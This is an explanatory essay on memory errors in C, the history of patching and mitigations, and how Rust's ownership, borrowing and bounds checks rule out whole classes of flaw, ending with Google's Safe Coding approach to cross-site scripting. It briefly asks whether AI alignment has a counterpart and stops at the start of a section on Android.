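# Memory-safe languages and the removal of a whole class of security flaws, with the question of a counterpart in AI alignment

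## Memory errors and the cycle of attack and patch

A program is memory-safe if it uses only memory it is entitled to use, within bounds and while that memory is still valid. C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and web browsers, rely on programmers to ensure this, and programmers make mistakes. For decades, the makers of such software fixed each flaw after someone found it, then waited for the next. From 2019, developers of Google's Android, and then of other large systems, began writing new code in Rust and other languages that prevent most of these errors, and the vendors' counts of memory flaws fell. This history is relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, because much alignment work also consists of finding a bad behaviour, training it away and waiting for the next. It is an open question whether designers could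 remove any whole class of AI failures.

### What a memory error is

A program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered bytes. A byte's number is its address, and a variable that holds an address is a pointer. When a function starts, the program automatically sets aside room for the function's local variables in an area called the stack, and it releases that room when the function returns. For data that must last longer, a C programmer requests a block from another area, the heap, by calling `malloc`, and releases it by calling `free`. C does not check that an access falls inside a block, or that the program still holds the block.

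Here is a loop that should set four scores to zero:

```c
int scores[4];
for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
    scores[i] = 0;
```

Array indexes in C start at zero, so the four scores are `scores[0]` to `scores[3]`. The programmer typed `<=` instead of `<`, so the loop runs a fifth time and writes a zero just past the end of the array, over whatever the program stores there. This is a buffer overflow, a read or write past the end of a block of memory.

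The other classic error concerns time:

```c
int *balance = malloc(sizeof(int));
*balance = 100;
free(balance);
*balance = 250;
```

The third line returns the block to the system, but `balance` still holds its address. In a longer program, the system may have given the same bytes to another part of the code before `balance` is used again, and that code will find 250 where its own data should be. This error, called a use-after-free, is easy to see in four lines, but in a browser the `free` and the later use may be in different files, written by different people years apart.

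*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), a survey of the field by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, calls the first kind a spatial error and the second a temporal error. Related errors include reading a variable before the program has stored anything in it and treating a piece of data as a different type from the one it has. The C and C++ standards class a write beyond an array's bounds as undefined behaviour, meaning that they place no requirements on how the program behaves. It may crash, carry on with a wrong number, or run perfectly on the developer's machine and fail on a customer's, which is one reason ordinary testing misses so many of these errors.

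Memory errors matter for security because data written in the wrong place can overwrite neighbouring bytes that the program is using. These may include the addresses of instructions it will run later, or a record of whether the current user is an administrator. If the misplaced data comes from outside, in a web page or a network message, an attacker may be able to choose what is written there, and with enough control can make the program do what they want with its own privileges. An error that only reads memory can also be harmful, since it may disclose secrets.

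Buffer overflows became notorious in 1988 with the Morris worm, a program that spread itself across the early internet. *SoK* (Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues, 2025) reports that use-after-free and heap overflow still rank first and second on a list of the weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit.

### Penetrate and patch, and its early critics

Usually, someone finds a flaw and either reports it to the software's maker or uses it in an attack. The maker writes a fix, the flaw receives a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures"), an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and users eventually install the new version. A single buffer overflow is easy to fix, but Cowan, Pu and colleagues observed in *StackGuard* (1998) that there are many of them and that each patch stops one attack on one program.

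Criticism of this routine predates the Morris worm. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force examined whether one computer could safely hold secret and unclassified data for users with different clearances. The Air Force tested such machines with "tiger teams", sanctioned attackers who tried to break in, and every known attempt had succeeded. In the panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) emphasized that a team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security remains unknown. Anderson concluded that a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit, and that designers must build security in from the start.

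Schell (1979), the Air Force officer who had managed that study, recounts in *Computer Security* how a tiger team broke into Multics, the best-designed system it had met. The manufacturer, Honeywell, corrected every implementation flaw that the team reported. The team then broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schell called this the "penetrate and patch treadmill" and gave reasons to expect it to continue. New attackers tend to find new holes even after earlier teams have found all they could. The holes come from human oversight in a hard design problem, so the fixes are likely to have holes as well. Attackers also have the advantage, because they need only one hole that the designer missed.

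Ranum (2000), a firewall designer, summed up the security practice of the day in *The Network Police Blotter* as "find a bug, fix a bug". In 2005 he put "Penetrate and Patch" third in an essay on the six dumbest ideas in computer security, which SamT (2010) shared with a mailing list in *Easy Read*. Ranum argued that if the method worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs by then, after ten years of two or three a month. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Lesson From the DNS Bug*, agreed that the "patch treadmill" had not worked for years. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great, but also essential* (2008) was a direct rebuttal to Ranum.

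Ranum draws his conclusion a little too quickly. Internet Explorer's developers kept adding code during those ten years, so bugs could have kept appearing at a steady rate even if patching did clean up the old code. The critics also had little to offer anyone who already owned a large C program. Szekeres and colleagues call rewriting such programs in safer languages the "most obvious solution" but also unrealistic, because billions of lines of C and C++ already exist and operating systems need low-level control.

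### What three generations of defence achieved

So the industry looked for ways to live with the flaws. A 2024 blog post by Google's security team divides the efforts before the move to memory-safe languages into three generations, beginning with reactive patching. Patching closes holes that attackers know about, and every software maker needs it. But the maker must keep staff ready for one incident after another, and users must constantly install updates. Users also remain exposed to unreported flaws and, until they install the patch, to reported ones, which attackers exploit ever faster. Automatic updates shorten the exposure to reported flaws. Ranum welcomed them in 2000 but noted that they only speed up patching. A patch changes a few lines of existing code and has no effect on code written later.

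Mitigations came next. They make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. A simple example is the stack canary, which Cowan and colleagues introduced in StackGuard. The stack holds the return address, which determines where the program goes when the current function ends. The compiler adds instructions that place a random value, the canary, beside that address when the function starts and check it just before the function returns. An overflow that runs from an array up to the return address must also write over the canary. If the value has changed, the program stops.

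To test this, Cowan and colleagues collected programs with known overflows and working attacks against them, recompiled the programs without changing their source code, and attacked again. The canary stopped the takeover in every case they studied, though in one case only after they had also recompiled the shared library that contained the flaw. The slowdown was moderate. *Canary StackGuard Overhead*, a part of the same work, reports an overhead of 69 to 125 per cent per function call for tiny functions that only add one to a number, but the added time per call is fixed, so it matters much less in functions that do more work. The canary protects the return address only if the overflow has to overwrite the canary first. Szekeres and colleagues point out that it does not detect a write that lands directly on the return address, as a wrong array index can produce.

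Control-flow integrity is a broader defence. Programs often look up the destination of a call while they run, and an attacker who can change the stored destination can divert the program. With control-flow integrity, the compiler works out which functions each such call could legitimately reach and inserts a check before the call. In the version that Houy and colleagues studied, a function qualifies if its inputs and output have the right types, which can leave many permitted targets. The check also cannot detect an attacker who corrupts only ordinary data, such as the record of who is an administrator. Houy and colleagues took four serious flaws from recent years, compiled the affected software with and without the protection, and ran publicly available exploits against both. The protection blocked two of the four. Four cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that some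 working exploits get past the protection. Adoption has been uneven. Android and Windows have built in control-flow integrity, while Linux and the open-source browsers have lagged, partly because old C code often breaks the rules that the checks enforce, which causes working software to fail.

Speed also determines which mitigations people use. Szekeres and colleagues estimate that protections that slow a program by more than roughly 10 per cent seldom reach production. The protections that shipped were therefore fast but partial, and determined attackers got past them. At two hacking contests in 2012, contestants broke into Google Chrome, by reputation one of the most secure browsers, four times. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, describe a repeating cycle in which makers deploy a defence, attackers bypass it, and a stronger one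 follows. In one case, researchers needed more than a decade to show that shuffling the location of code in memory could not by itself stop the attacks it was meant to prevent. All these defences act after the error has happened. A canary, for example, does not warn a programmer who types `<=` for `<`, so the program ships with the flaw.

The third generation tried to find flaws before attackers did. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Because many memory errors cause no visible failure, testers also compile extra checks, called sanitizers, into a test version of the program to halt it as soon as it misuses memory. Google built many of these tools and credits all three generations with making products much stronger. But somebody has to set up fuzzing for each component, sort through the results and fix the flaws. Google found that teams needed constant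 pressure to do this, which left much of the code unfuzzed. Even thorough fuzzing doesn't give high assurance, since people have still found vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code.

This is unsurprising given the older arguments. A fuzzer can test only the inputs it tries, and Schell had already remarked that trying every possible program against a substantial computer would take longer than the sun will last. Anderson's verdict on tiger teams also applies to fuzzers, because when one finds nothing, we still don't know whether the program is secure. And a fuzzer, like a tiger team, can find a flaw only after someone has written it.

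### Defence by construction

Anderson and Schell's alternative was defence by construction, which means building a system so that a whole class of flaw cannot arise, instead of finding the flaws one by one. Schell's example was the security kernel, a small piece of software and hardware through which every access to information must pass. Its designers first wrote the access rules as a mathematical model, and then proved that no program outside the kernel, whatever it did, could get at data the rules forbade. The proof therefore covered attacks that the designers "never contemplated". Evaluators no longer had to imagine break-ins and only had to check that the kernel followed the model. The guarantee is only as reliable as that check, which takes considerable work.

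Bounds checking is the simplest case, and it is older still. In the early 1960s Tony Hoare led the design of a compiler for the language ALGOL 60 at Elliott Brothers, a small British computer manufacturer. Hoare (1980) recalls in his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, that the first principle was that no program in the language could make the computer "run wild". Every time a program used an array, the machine therefore compared the index with the array's upper and lower limits. With this check, the faulty loop above clears its four scores, reaches `i = 4`, and stops with an error message. The programmer still has to fix the bug, and a sudden stop can itself do damage in a program that people depend on. But the check prevents every write outside the array, whichever mistake produced the bad index and however clever the person who supplied it, whereas a canary detects only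 one kind of damage, in one place, after it has happened.

Years later the company asked its customers if they wanted an option to switch the checks off for speed. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often their programs got an index wrong in daily use. Hoare noted with "fear and horror" that in 1980 language designers and users had still not learned this lesson. The lecture also states the principle more generally, saying that a notation should maximise the number of errors "which cannot be made", or which the compiler can reliably detect. Hoare credits this version to colleagues who in 1963 rejected his proposal to relax one of ALGOL's rules.

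C is hard to repair in this way because a C pointer is a bare address, with no record of where its block ends. SoftBound, a research tool that Szekeres and colleagues discuss, keeps that record in a separate table and checks every access against it. It stops all spatial errors if every module is checked this way, but it slows programs by 67 per cent on average, far more than the industry has tolerated. It would also miss the second C example, where the address is within bounds but the block has been freed. Many languages prevent that error by removing `free` and reclaiming memory automatically, which adds some overhead while the program runs. Rust's compiler instead rejects such a program before it runs.

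## How Rust rules memory errors out

### Garbage collection and its price

Programmers in Java, Kotlin and Go do not call `free`. Instead, a garbage collector runs alongside the program and periodically reclaims the blocks of memory that the program can no longer reach. It never reclaims a block that the program can still reach, so a use-after-free cannot happen. These languages also check array indexes while the program runs, as Hoare's ALGOL compiler did. For most software, the added safety is worth the extra work at run time.

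Garbage collection is harder to use in kernels (the cores of operating systems), drivers (the code that operates particular devices) and browsers. Their programmers often need to control exactly how data is laid out in memory, and they can't easily accept pauses at moments they didn't choose. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, a 2021 article by Ralf Jung and colleagues, describes a less obvious drawback. To keep collection efficient, garbage-collected languages generally forbid pointers into the middle of a data structure. A Java program can read or set an element of an array of integers, but it can't hold a pointer to that element unless the programmer makes each element a separate object, which slows the program and reduces control over memory layout.

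To measure how much a high-level language slows a kernel, Cutler, Kaashoek and Morris (2018), in *The benefits and costs of writing a POSIX kernel in a high-level language*, wrote a kernel called Biscuit in Go. Where they had nearly identical code in both languages, the Go version ran 5 to 15 per cent slower than the C version. In tests with the web server NGINX, the longest pause for garbage collection was 115 microseconds, and the worst total delay to one request was 600 microseconds. In a 2019 article with the same title, they reported that the garbage collector used at most 3 per cent of processor time, and judged an overall slowdown of 15 per cent acceptable where performance is not critical. They also counted 40 Linux vulnerabilities from 2017 in which a memory error let an attacker run code. A language like Go would have prevented the attacker from running code in all 40.

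So a garbage-collected kernel is possible, and much of the objection is about speed. But Biscuit's slowdown is around the 10 per cent limit that Szekeres and colleagues estimated for protections that get used in practice. Its designers found it hardest to decide what to do when the kernel runs out of heap memory. Ordinary programs mostly avoid this problem because they can crash and leave the operating system to clean up, but a kernel has nothing underneath it to do that.

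Most of the critical bugs Mozilla found in its Firefox browser involved memory, so it had good reason to sponsor an alternative. Rust was developed at Mozilla Research with help from a large outside community and reached its first stable version in 2015. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) traces Rust's central idea, ownership, through earlier research languages such as Cyclone and Vault, which never reached mainstream use, and through modern C++, which offers tools for managing ownership but whose compiler cannot enforce their correct use.

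### Ownership and moves

Rust has no garbage collector, and its programmers do not normally release memory by hand either. The compiler works out where the use of a block of memory must end and inserts code there to release it. *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of Rust's official textbook, gives the three rules that make this possible. Every value has an owner, usually a variable. It has only one owner at a time. When the owner goes out of scope, the program drops the value and releases its memory. A variable's scope is the stretch of code in which it exists, typically from its declaration to the closing brace of the surrounding code block.

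The second rule matters as soon as two variables could lay claim to the same data:

```rust
let a = String::from("Ada");
let b = a;
println!("{a}");
```

The letters of the name are on the heap, and `a` holds their address and length. The second line copies the address but not the letters. If both variables owned the letters, the program would release the same block twice at the end of the scope, an error called a double free, which can corrupt memory. Rust prevents this by treating the assignment as a move, so `b` becomes the owner and the program can no longer use `a`. The compiler therefore rejects the third line as a use of a moved value. Passing a string to a function also moves ownership to the function, so the caller can no longer use the string. A programmer who wants two independent strings has to make a full copy with `a.clone()`. Plain numbers are copied rather than moved, since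 they have no heap block to share.

### Borrowing: many readers or one writer

Moves alone would make programming tedious, because a function that appends an item to a list would have to take ownership of the list and then return it. Rust therefore lets a function borrow a value through a reference, a pointer whose use the compiler tracks. A shared reference, written `&`, allows only reading, and a program can have any number of them to the same value. A mutable reference, written `&mut`, also allows writing, but no other reference to that value can be used while it is in use.

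It may not be obvious what this has to do with freed memory. Here is a Rust version of a mistake that *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* uses to motivate the rule:

```rust
let mut v = vec![3, 5];
let second = &mut v[1];
v.push(8);
println!("{}", *second);
```

The first line makes a vector, a list that can grow. The second line takes a reference to the vector's second element, and the third appends an 8. If the vector's block of memory is full, `push` allocates a larger one, moves the elements there and frees the old one. The reference `second` would then point into freed memory, and the last line would be a use-after-free. The equivalent C++ program compiles, but Rust's compiler rejects the third line because `push` needs a mutable reference to the vector while `second` is still in use.

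In this example, `push` releases the memory without the programmer writing `free`, and in a real program the call to `push` may be several layers down in someone else's code. A rule against changing data while another part of the program holds a pointer to it catches the error even if the programmer knows none of this.

The same rule also prevents data races. A data race occurs when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes. Java and Go permit data races, but safe Rust rules them out at compile time because no other thread can access memory while one thread is allowed to write to it.

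### Lifetimes and a worked example

To apply these rules, the compiler assigns every reference a lifetime, the part of the program over which the reference must remain valid. The lifetime of `second` begins in the second line of the vector example and ends at its last use, in the fourth. The `push` falls in between, which causes the error. Without the fourth line, the program compiles because the borrow ends before the `push`.

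A further rule ties references to owners. In the words of an early edition of the textbook's chapter, Rust's *References and Borrowing*, "any borrow must last for a smaller scope than the owner". It is this rule that stops a function from returning a pointer to freed memory. In C, such a function could look like this:

```c
int *make_balance(void) {
    int *balance = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *balance = 100;
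    free(balance);
    return balance;
}
```

A C compiler accepts it, at most with a warning, and the caller receives an address that looks perfectly normal.

The nearest attempt in Rust is shorter:

```rust
fn make_balance() -> &i32 {
    let balance = Box::new(100);
    &balance
}
```

`Box::new` puts the number on the heap, much as `malloc` does in C. The type `&i32` is a reference to a 32-bit integer, and the last line, which has no semicolon, is the return value. The code never calls `free`, but `balance` owns the box, so the program would release it at the closing brace and leave the caller with the same bad pointer as in C.

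The compiler stops at the first line. A returned reference has to borrow from something that outlasts the call, normally one of the function's arguments, and this function has no arguments. A determined programmer can get past that complaint by naming a lifetime:

```rust
fn make_balance<'a>() -> &'a i32 {
    let balance = Box::new(100);
    &balance
}
```

Here `'a` stands for whatever lifetime the caller chooses, and any such lifetime extends at least to the end of the call. But `balance` goes out of scope before the call is over. The borrow would outlast its owner, so the compiler rejects the function again, this time because it returns a reference to its own local data. No choice of annotation will help, since a lifetime only describes how long data must last and does nothing to keep it alive. The repair is to return the box itself:

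```rust
fn make_balance() -> Box<i32> {
    Box::new(100)
}
```

Ownership now moves to the caller, and the program releases the box once, when the caller's variable goes out of scope.

The compiler does this by checking each function separately, relying on the declared types of the functions it calls, so it does not have to trace the whole program. Jung and colleagues give the example of `index_mut`, which returns a reference to an element of a vector. Its type gives that reference and the borrow of the vector the same lifetime, so the program cannot otherwise use the vector while the caller keeps the reference. The compiler can enforce this without reading the body of `index_mut`. The check works just as well when the release and the later use are in different files written years apart, a separation that makes the error so hard for people to find.

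All this happens before the program runs. At run time, a Rust reference is the same kind of pointer value that C uses, as Item 15 of the handbook *Effective Rust* points out.

### Bounds checks

An index is different, because its value may come from a file or a user and the compiler often cannot know it in advance. Here Rust falls back on Hoare's method and checks while the program runs. This is the faulty loop from the first C example:

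```rust
let mut scores = [0; 4];
for i in 0..=4 {
    scores[i] = 0;
}
```

It compiles, but it panics when the check fails. A panic is Rust's controlled stop, which ends the current thread unless the programmer has arranged otherwise. A Rust programmer would more likely write `for score in &mut scores { *score = 0; }`, which steps through the elements directly, so there is no index to get wrong or to check.

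### Unsafe code and how far a reviewer must look

Rust's compiler accepts a program only if it can establish that the rules hold, so it rejects some programs that would have run correctly. A doubly linked list, in which each item points to both its neighbours, does not fit the ownership rules. Programmers also have to write code that accesses hardware or calls existing C libraries, and the compiler cannot check that code.

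According to Rust's official textbook, a block marked `unsafe` permits five additional operations: following a raw pointer (one that the compiler does not track), calling a function marked unsafe, using a global variable that can change, implementing an unsafe trait (a set of methods that must meet conditions the compiler can't verify), and reading the fields of a union, which stores different types of data in the same bytes. The compiler still checks types inside the block and applies the borrowing rules to ordinary references.

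The textbook's example is `split_at_mut`, which splits a list at a given position and returns a mutable reference to each part. This is harmless because the parts don't overlap, but the compiler detects only that the function borrows the same list twice. The library's programmers therefore build the two references from raw pointers in an unsafe block. Before that block, the function checks that the position lies within the list and panics if it doesn't. Callers get two references subject to the usual rules and don't have to write `unsafe` themselves.

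`Mutex`, the standard lock, follows the same pattern. It lets several threads change the same data, which the borrowing rules on their own would forbid. But a thread must first acquire the lock, and only one thread can hold it at a time, so there is never more than one writer.

How much code does a reviewer have to read to be confident in such a wrapper? The textbook assures readers that any memory-safety error must be inside an unsafe block. Taken literally, that is wrong. Jung (2016), in *The Scope of Unsafe*, complained that even academic researchers working on Rust had made this mistake. Rust's *Working with Unsafe*, a chapter of the official guide to unsafe code, demonstrates the problem with a function much like this one:

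```rust
fn nth(scores: &[i32], i: usize) -> i32 {
    if i < scores.len() {
        unsafe { *scores.get_unchecked(i) }
    } else {
        0
    }
}
```

`get_unchecked` reads an element without a bounds check, which is fine here because the line above has already checked the index. If that line used `<=` instead of `<`, the same slip as in the C loop, the function could read past the end of the list. The unsafe block would be unchanged, and the mistake would be in the safe code it depends on.

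Jung's example is the vector, which stores a pointer to its block of memory, the size of the block, and the number of elements in use. Someone could add a method that increases the element count by two. The method would contain no unsafe code, and the compiler would treat it as integer arithmetic, but afterwards the program could access two elements that nobody had stored.

Privacy keeps the damage local. The three fields are private to the module (a unit of code with its own boundary) that defines the vector, and the compiler stops outside code from accessing them. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole module, including its safe functions, but nothing beyond it. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for its Rust programmers set the same boundary. Reading the module is more work than reading only the marked blocks, but far less than reading every program that uses a vector. Jung argues that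 without private fields, one would have to check the entire program, and Rust's safety promise would be close to useless.

### Soundness and the RustBelt proof

A reviewer of unsafe code checks whether it is sound. The Rust reference manual, under *Behavior considered undefined*, defines unsafe code as sound if no safe code that uses it can trigger undefined behaviour. This includes safe code that nobody has written yet, so a library that works in every existing program is still unsound if some possible safe program could make it misuse memory. For the language as a whole, soundness means that a program written only in safe Rust cannot cause undefined behaviour. In practice, this requires the libraries it relies on to be sound and the compiler and hardware to work correctly.

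When Jung and colleagues began RustBelt, nobody had formally proved Rust's safety claims. The usual way to prove a language safe is to start from a fixed set of rules for which programs the compiler accepts, then show that every accepted program is safe. This method does not work for Rust because each library containing unsafe code extends what safe programs can do, and people keep writing new libraries.

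The solution was to define what each type means, rather than which code the compiler will accept. Owning a vector, for example, means holding a pointer to a block of the stated size that actually contains the stated number of elements. A function then has its declared type if it behaves properly whenever its arguments fit the meaning of their types, even if it contains unsafe code. Each type also needs a second definition, of what a shared reference to it permits. A shared reference to an integer permits only reading, while one to a `Mutex` also permits writing once a thread has the lock.

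Jung and colleagues applied this to λRust, a small formal language that they designed to capture the central features of Rust. The proof has three parts:

1. Every typing rule of λRust is correct when one reads the types by their meanings.
2. A program that is well-typed in this sense never makes an invalid memory access and never has a data race.
3. For each library with unsafe code, the model yields a specific condition to prove, and a library that satisfies it is safe to use from any safe program.

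So a λRust program is safe if all its unsafe code is in libraries that meet their conditions. The team proved the first two parts once and for all, and the third for λRust versions of several widely used library components, including `Mutex` and `thread::spawn`, which starts a new thread. They checked the proofs with Coq, a program that verifies each step. They also found a previously unknown bug in Rust's standard library, which is decent evidence that the model was close enough to the real language to be useful.

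λRust is still not Rust, however. Jung and colleagues left out traits, the faster and weaker forms of synchronisation that the real library uses, the clean-up that follows a panic, and the automatic release of values at the end of a scope, which had already caused soundness problems in practice. Their `Mutex` used a simple lock of their own in place of the operating system's. The proof also concerns the language and not the compiler that translates it. And the reference manual, in Rust's list of undefined behaviours, warns that the list is incomplete and that no formal model of the rules for unsafe code exists. RustBelt gives strong reason to believe that the design holds together, but it can't certify any particular Rust program.

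The real standard library is a much larger target. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, reports that of its some 34,000 functions, about 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 are safe functions that contain unsafe code. The paper describes an open contest, with cash rewards, to prove these functions free of undefined behaviour. By March 2026 a tool had automatically generated 16,748 proof attempts, each covering all possible inputs to one function, and 11,970 had succeeded. About two thirds of the attempts, though, were for functions with no unsafe code of their own, where the risk was lowest to begin with. The main tool also does not check for data races or for violations of the aliasing rules, which govern when two pointers may refer to the same data.

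### What the guarantee leaves out

Rust's safety guarantee covers only undefined behaviour. Rust's guide to unsafe code lists other problems that still count as safe, such as deadlocks (where threads wait for each other forever), memory leaks, arithmetic overflow, aborting the program, and deleting the production database.

Safe Rust allows memory leaks, integer overflows and panics because none of them breaks memory safety. The program never frees a leaked block, so no pointer to it can dangle, although enough leaks will exhaust the machine's memory. An overflow produces a wrong number, but if safe code uses that number as an index, the bounds check still applies. A panic on a failed check is intended to stop the program before it makes an invalid access, though an attacker who can trigger the panic at will can keep a service down.

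Rust's guarantee does not cover logic errors or wrong permissions. Brown University's *What Is Ownership?*, a teaching version of the textbook chapter, gives the example of a web application that deletes its database when anyone visits a certain public address, without asking for a password. Such a program can use memory correctly, and the compiler has no information about who should be allowed to delete what.

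Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues (2026), in *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems*, found a subtler gap. Some of them had built Sesame, which protects personal data in web applications by wrapping it in containers with private fields. They then wrote a library that uses unsafe code to read private fields so that it can convert data to text. A testing tool for undefined behaviour confirmed that the code was sound. Yet an application that used the library could write the protected data to its log, even though the application itself contained no unsafe code.

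Tiffany and colleagues broke RedLeaf, an experimental operating system, in a similar way. RedLeaf's designers assumed that a component holding a shared reference could only read the data behind it, so the kernel would not have to repair that data after a crash. But standard types such as `RefCell` legitimately allow writing through a shared reference. Tiffany and colleagues wrote a scheduler, the component that chooses which thread runs next, and had it remove a thread from the shared queue and then crash. The kernel did not restore the entry, so the thread never ran again.

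In both cases the designers had relied on a property that holds in purely safe code but that sound unsafe code is allowed to break. Banning unsafe code would close the gap but is hardly practical. Tiffany and colleagues cite a study of the 500 most-used Rust packages, which found that more than half called into unsafe code, even without counting the standard library.

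## Why vendors changed language, and who did the work

The largest software makers committed to Rust for low-level code some years after its first stable release, mostly between 2019 and 2021. By then they had counted how many of their security flaws were memory errors and found that fixing these errors one at a time was getting more expensive.

### The 70 per cent counts

The best-known count came from Matt Miller, an engineer in Microsoft's Security Response Center, who presented it at a conference in Israel in early 2019. According to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, Miller sorted the vulnerabilities that Microsoft had patched over 12 years by root cause, and about 70 per cent were memory errors. The centre repeated the figure that July in *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019). Its staff had triaged every vulnerability reported to Microsoft since 2004,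 and each year about 70 per cent of those that received a CVE were memory errors. The count covers only flaws that were found and fixed, and it weights minor and disastrous flaws equally.

*We need a safer systems programming language* (Microsoft, 2019) reported that the 70 per cent share had barely moved in over a decade, even though Microsoft had given its programmers static analysers, fuzzers, coding guides, training and compilers with built-in mitigations. Gavin Thomas, a manager at the centre, argued that a programmer's job is to write features and that the language should prevent memory errors. In another post that month, Microsoft (2019) inferred that if programmers had written the same software in Rust, most likely none of that 70 per cent would have occurred. This is best read as an upper limit, since some of the code would have needed unsafe blocks.

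The slides of a later talk, Miller (2020), include a memory error that Miller had introduced into the Windows kernel in 2016 and that an outside researcher later found. Miller had been a core contributor to Metasploit, a toolkit for exploiting flaws, so ignorance of memory errors is very unlikely to have been the cause.

Google's Chrome team published a similar share in 2020 but counted only serious bugs. Chromium's *Memory safety* covers 912 security bugs rated high or critical since 2015, all affecting the browser's Stable channel, the version for ordinary users. Around 70 per cent were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs. Excluding less serious bugs probably raises the share, because a memory error often lets an attacker run code.

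The match between the two figures is partly luck. Miller's slides put the share of memory errors at about 66 per cent for Apple's iOS 12, 72 per cent for macOS 10.14 and 90 per cent for Android. Google's figures for Android were lower, at about 70 per cent of high-severity flaws in 2021 and, in a later post, 76 per cent of the vulnerabilities of 2019. The vendors chose different periods and severities, so 70 per cent is not a constant, but memory errors made up well over half of the flaws in every count.

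In Mozilla's *Implications of Rewriting a Browser Component in Rust* (2019), Diane Hosfelt asked how many security bugs Rust would have prevented in the part of Firefox that applies CSS, the style rules of a web page. Mozilla had recently replaced that component's roughly 160,000 lines of C++ with 85,000 lines of Rust, according to Rust Blog's *Fearless Concurrency in Firefox Quantum* (2017). Hosfelt judged that 51 of the component's 69 security bugs since 2002, or 73.9 per cent, would have been impossible if Mozilla had used Rust from the start. Of the 34 bugs rated high or critical, 32 involved memory.

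In one of the "impossible" bugs, the programmer used the wrong variable as an index, and the program read past the end of an array. Hosfelt translated the faulty code literally into Rust and noted that the compiler would accept it, but that the bounds check would make the program crash instead of leaking data. Hosfelt also counted integer overflows as prevented, which is a little generous, because safe Rust allows them.

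The rewrite even brought back an old flaw. Mozilla had added a check to stop web pages from discovering which sites a user had visited. The engineers overlooked that check when they wrote the Rust version, and they had temporarily switched off the mechanism that tested for it to make their automated tests run faster. Mozilla undertook the rewrite because it wanted to style pages on several processor cores at once, which it had twice failed to do in C++. Hosfelt called the security gain a "happy byproduct".

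### What the old defences cost

Google says that the Android team began moving to memory-safe languages around 2019 because memory flaws were becoming more costly and complicated to manage. Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) reports that the team's tools were finding bugs faster than programmers could fix them. In a complex C++ program, often only a handful of people can write and review a fix, and some of their fixes are wrong.

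Sandboxing also used a lot of resources. A sandbox runs risky code in a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over the code gains little. Chrome and Android follow a "Rule of 2", which allows code to have at most two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, it is written in a memory-unsafe language, and it runs with high privileges. A C++ program that reads images from the web already has the first two, so it must run in a sandbox. Every extra process takes up memory, and on a phone the system must then close background apps and browser tabs more often. Chromium's developers reported that the rule was stopping them from shipping features because a new process sometimes used too many resources.

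Vendors concluded that removing bugs at the source had become the cheapest way to stay ahead of attackers. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) says that sandboxing and fuzzing were reaching their limits and could no longer defeat real attacks on their own.

### Safe Coding and cross-site scripting

Google had another reason to expect prevention to work, because its security engineers had already tried it on a different class of flaw. Suppose a photo-sharing site runs this line in a user's browser to announce a new album:

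```js
notice.innerHTML = "New album: " + album.title;
```

The browser treats whatever the program assigns to `innerHTML` as part of the page's code. If the album's owner names the album `<img src=x onerror="steal()">`, the browser fails to load the nonexistent image and runs the function `steal()` with the victim's privileges. This is cross-site scripting, or XSS, in which an attacker makes a web page run the attacker's script. The program can prevent this by escaping the title, replacing `<` with `&lt;` and so on, so that the browser displays those characters instead of treating them as code.

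*Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) explained why good programmers kept getting this wrong. The correct treatment depends on where the text will go, so a link needs a different check from a caption. The text may also have passed through a database and several programs, and the programmer has to know whether any of them already cleaned it. A large web application can have thousands of such paths. Google trained its developers and reviewed their code, which reduced XSS bugs but gave no confidence that they were gone.

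Christoph Kern and other Google engineers therefore changed the tools so that ordinary application code could not contain the mistake. Programmers now build pages from templates, which automatically escape each piece of text according to where it appears in the page. The build tools reject any direct use of `innerHTML` and refer the programmer to the safe replacement. Text that is meant to act as page code, such as a user's profile with bold words and links, must have the type `SafeHtml`, which the template does not escape. Only a few small libraries can turn a plain string into `SafeHtml`, for example by stripping out any scripts, and security experts review each library.

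The arrangement is much like Rust's, in that the compiler and build tools check most of the program and experts have to be right about the small remainder. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Google compared the exempt sections to Rust's `unsafe` blocks.

Google calls the general method Safe Coding, which means enforcing security rules through languages, libraries and build tools. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) argues that the rate of common flaws depends on programmers' tools, and that telling programmers to be careful does little to reduce it. In one of Kern's examples, a careful programmer fixes a memory leak by freeing an object that code elsewhere still uses, which creates a use-after-free bug.

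One of Google's largest applications moved to the strict templates in early 2013. XSS reports about it in Google's bug tracker fell from 31 in 2012 to four in the year to mid-2014, with none in the last six months. Reports about a second application, which was still moving to the templates, fell from 21 to nine. Kern called these observations anecdotal because bug counts also depend on the size of the code and the training of its programmers, and because nobody knows how many bugs there would have been without the templates.

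The later figures are harder to dismiss. Kern (2024) wrote that a single large application such as Gmail used to have tens of XSS flaws a year. In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) put the total for hundreds of applications at less than one report a year. Google Photos, which had used the method from the start, had never had one. Google also gave database commands their own type to prevent SQL injection, where an attacker's text changes a command. In more than a decade, nobody had reported an SQL injection in the hundreds of applications that used this type. These are Google's figures for its own code, with no control group. But Google pays outsiders to report such flaws, so the counts are unlikely to have fallen because people stopped looking.

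Kern said the method protects well-meaning programmers from accidents. A determined programmer could rebuild an attacker's text out of trusted single characters, and the compiler would accept the result. Kern did not consider this a serious problem at Google, because such code would look obviously wrong to anyone who read it. Upkeep took only a small team of security engineers, who maintained the libraries and checks for thousands of developers.

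### How Rust got into Android

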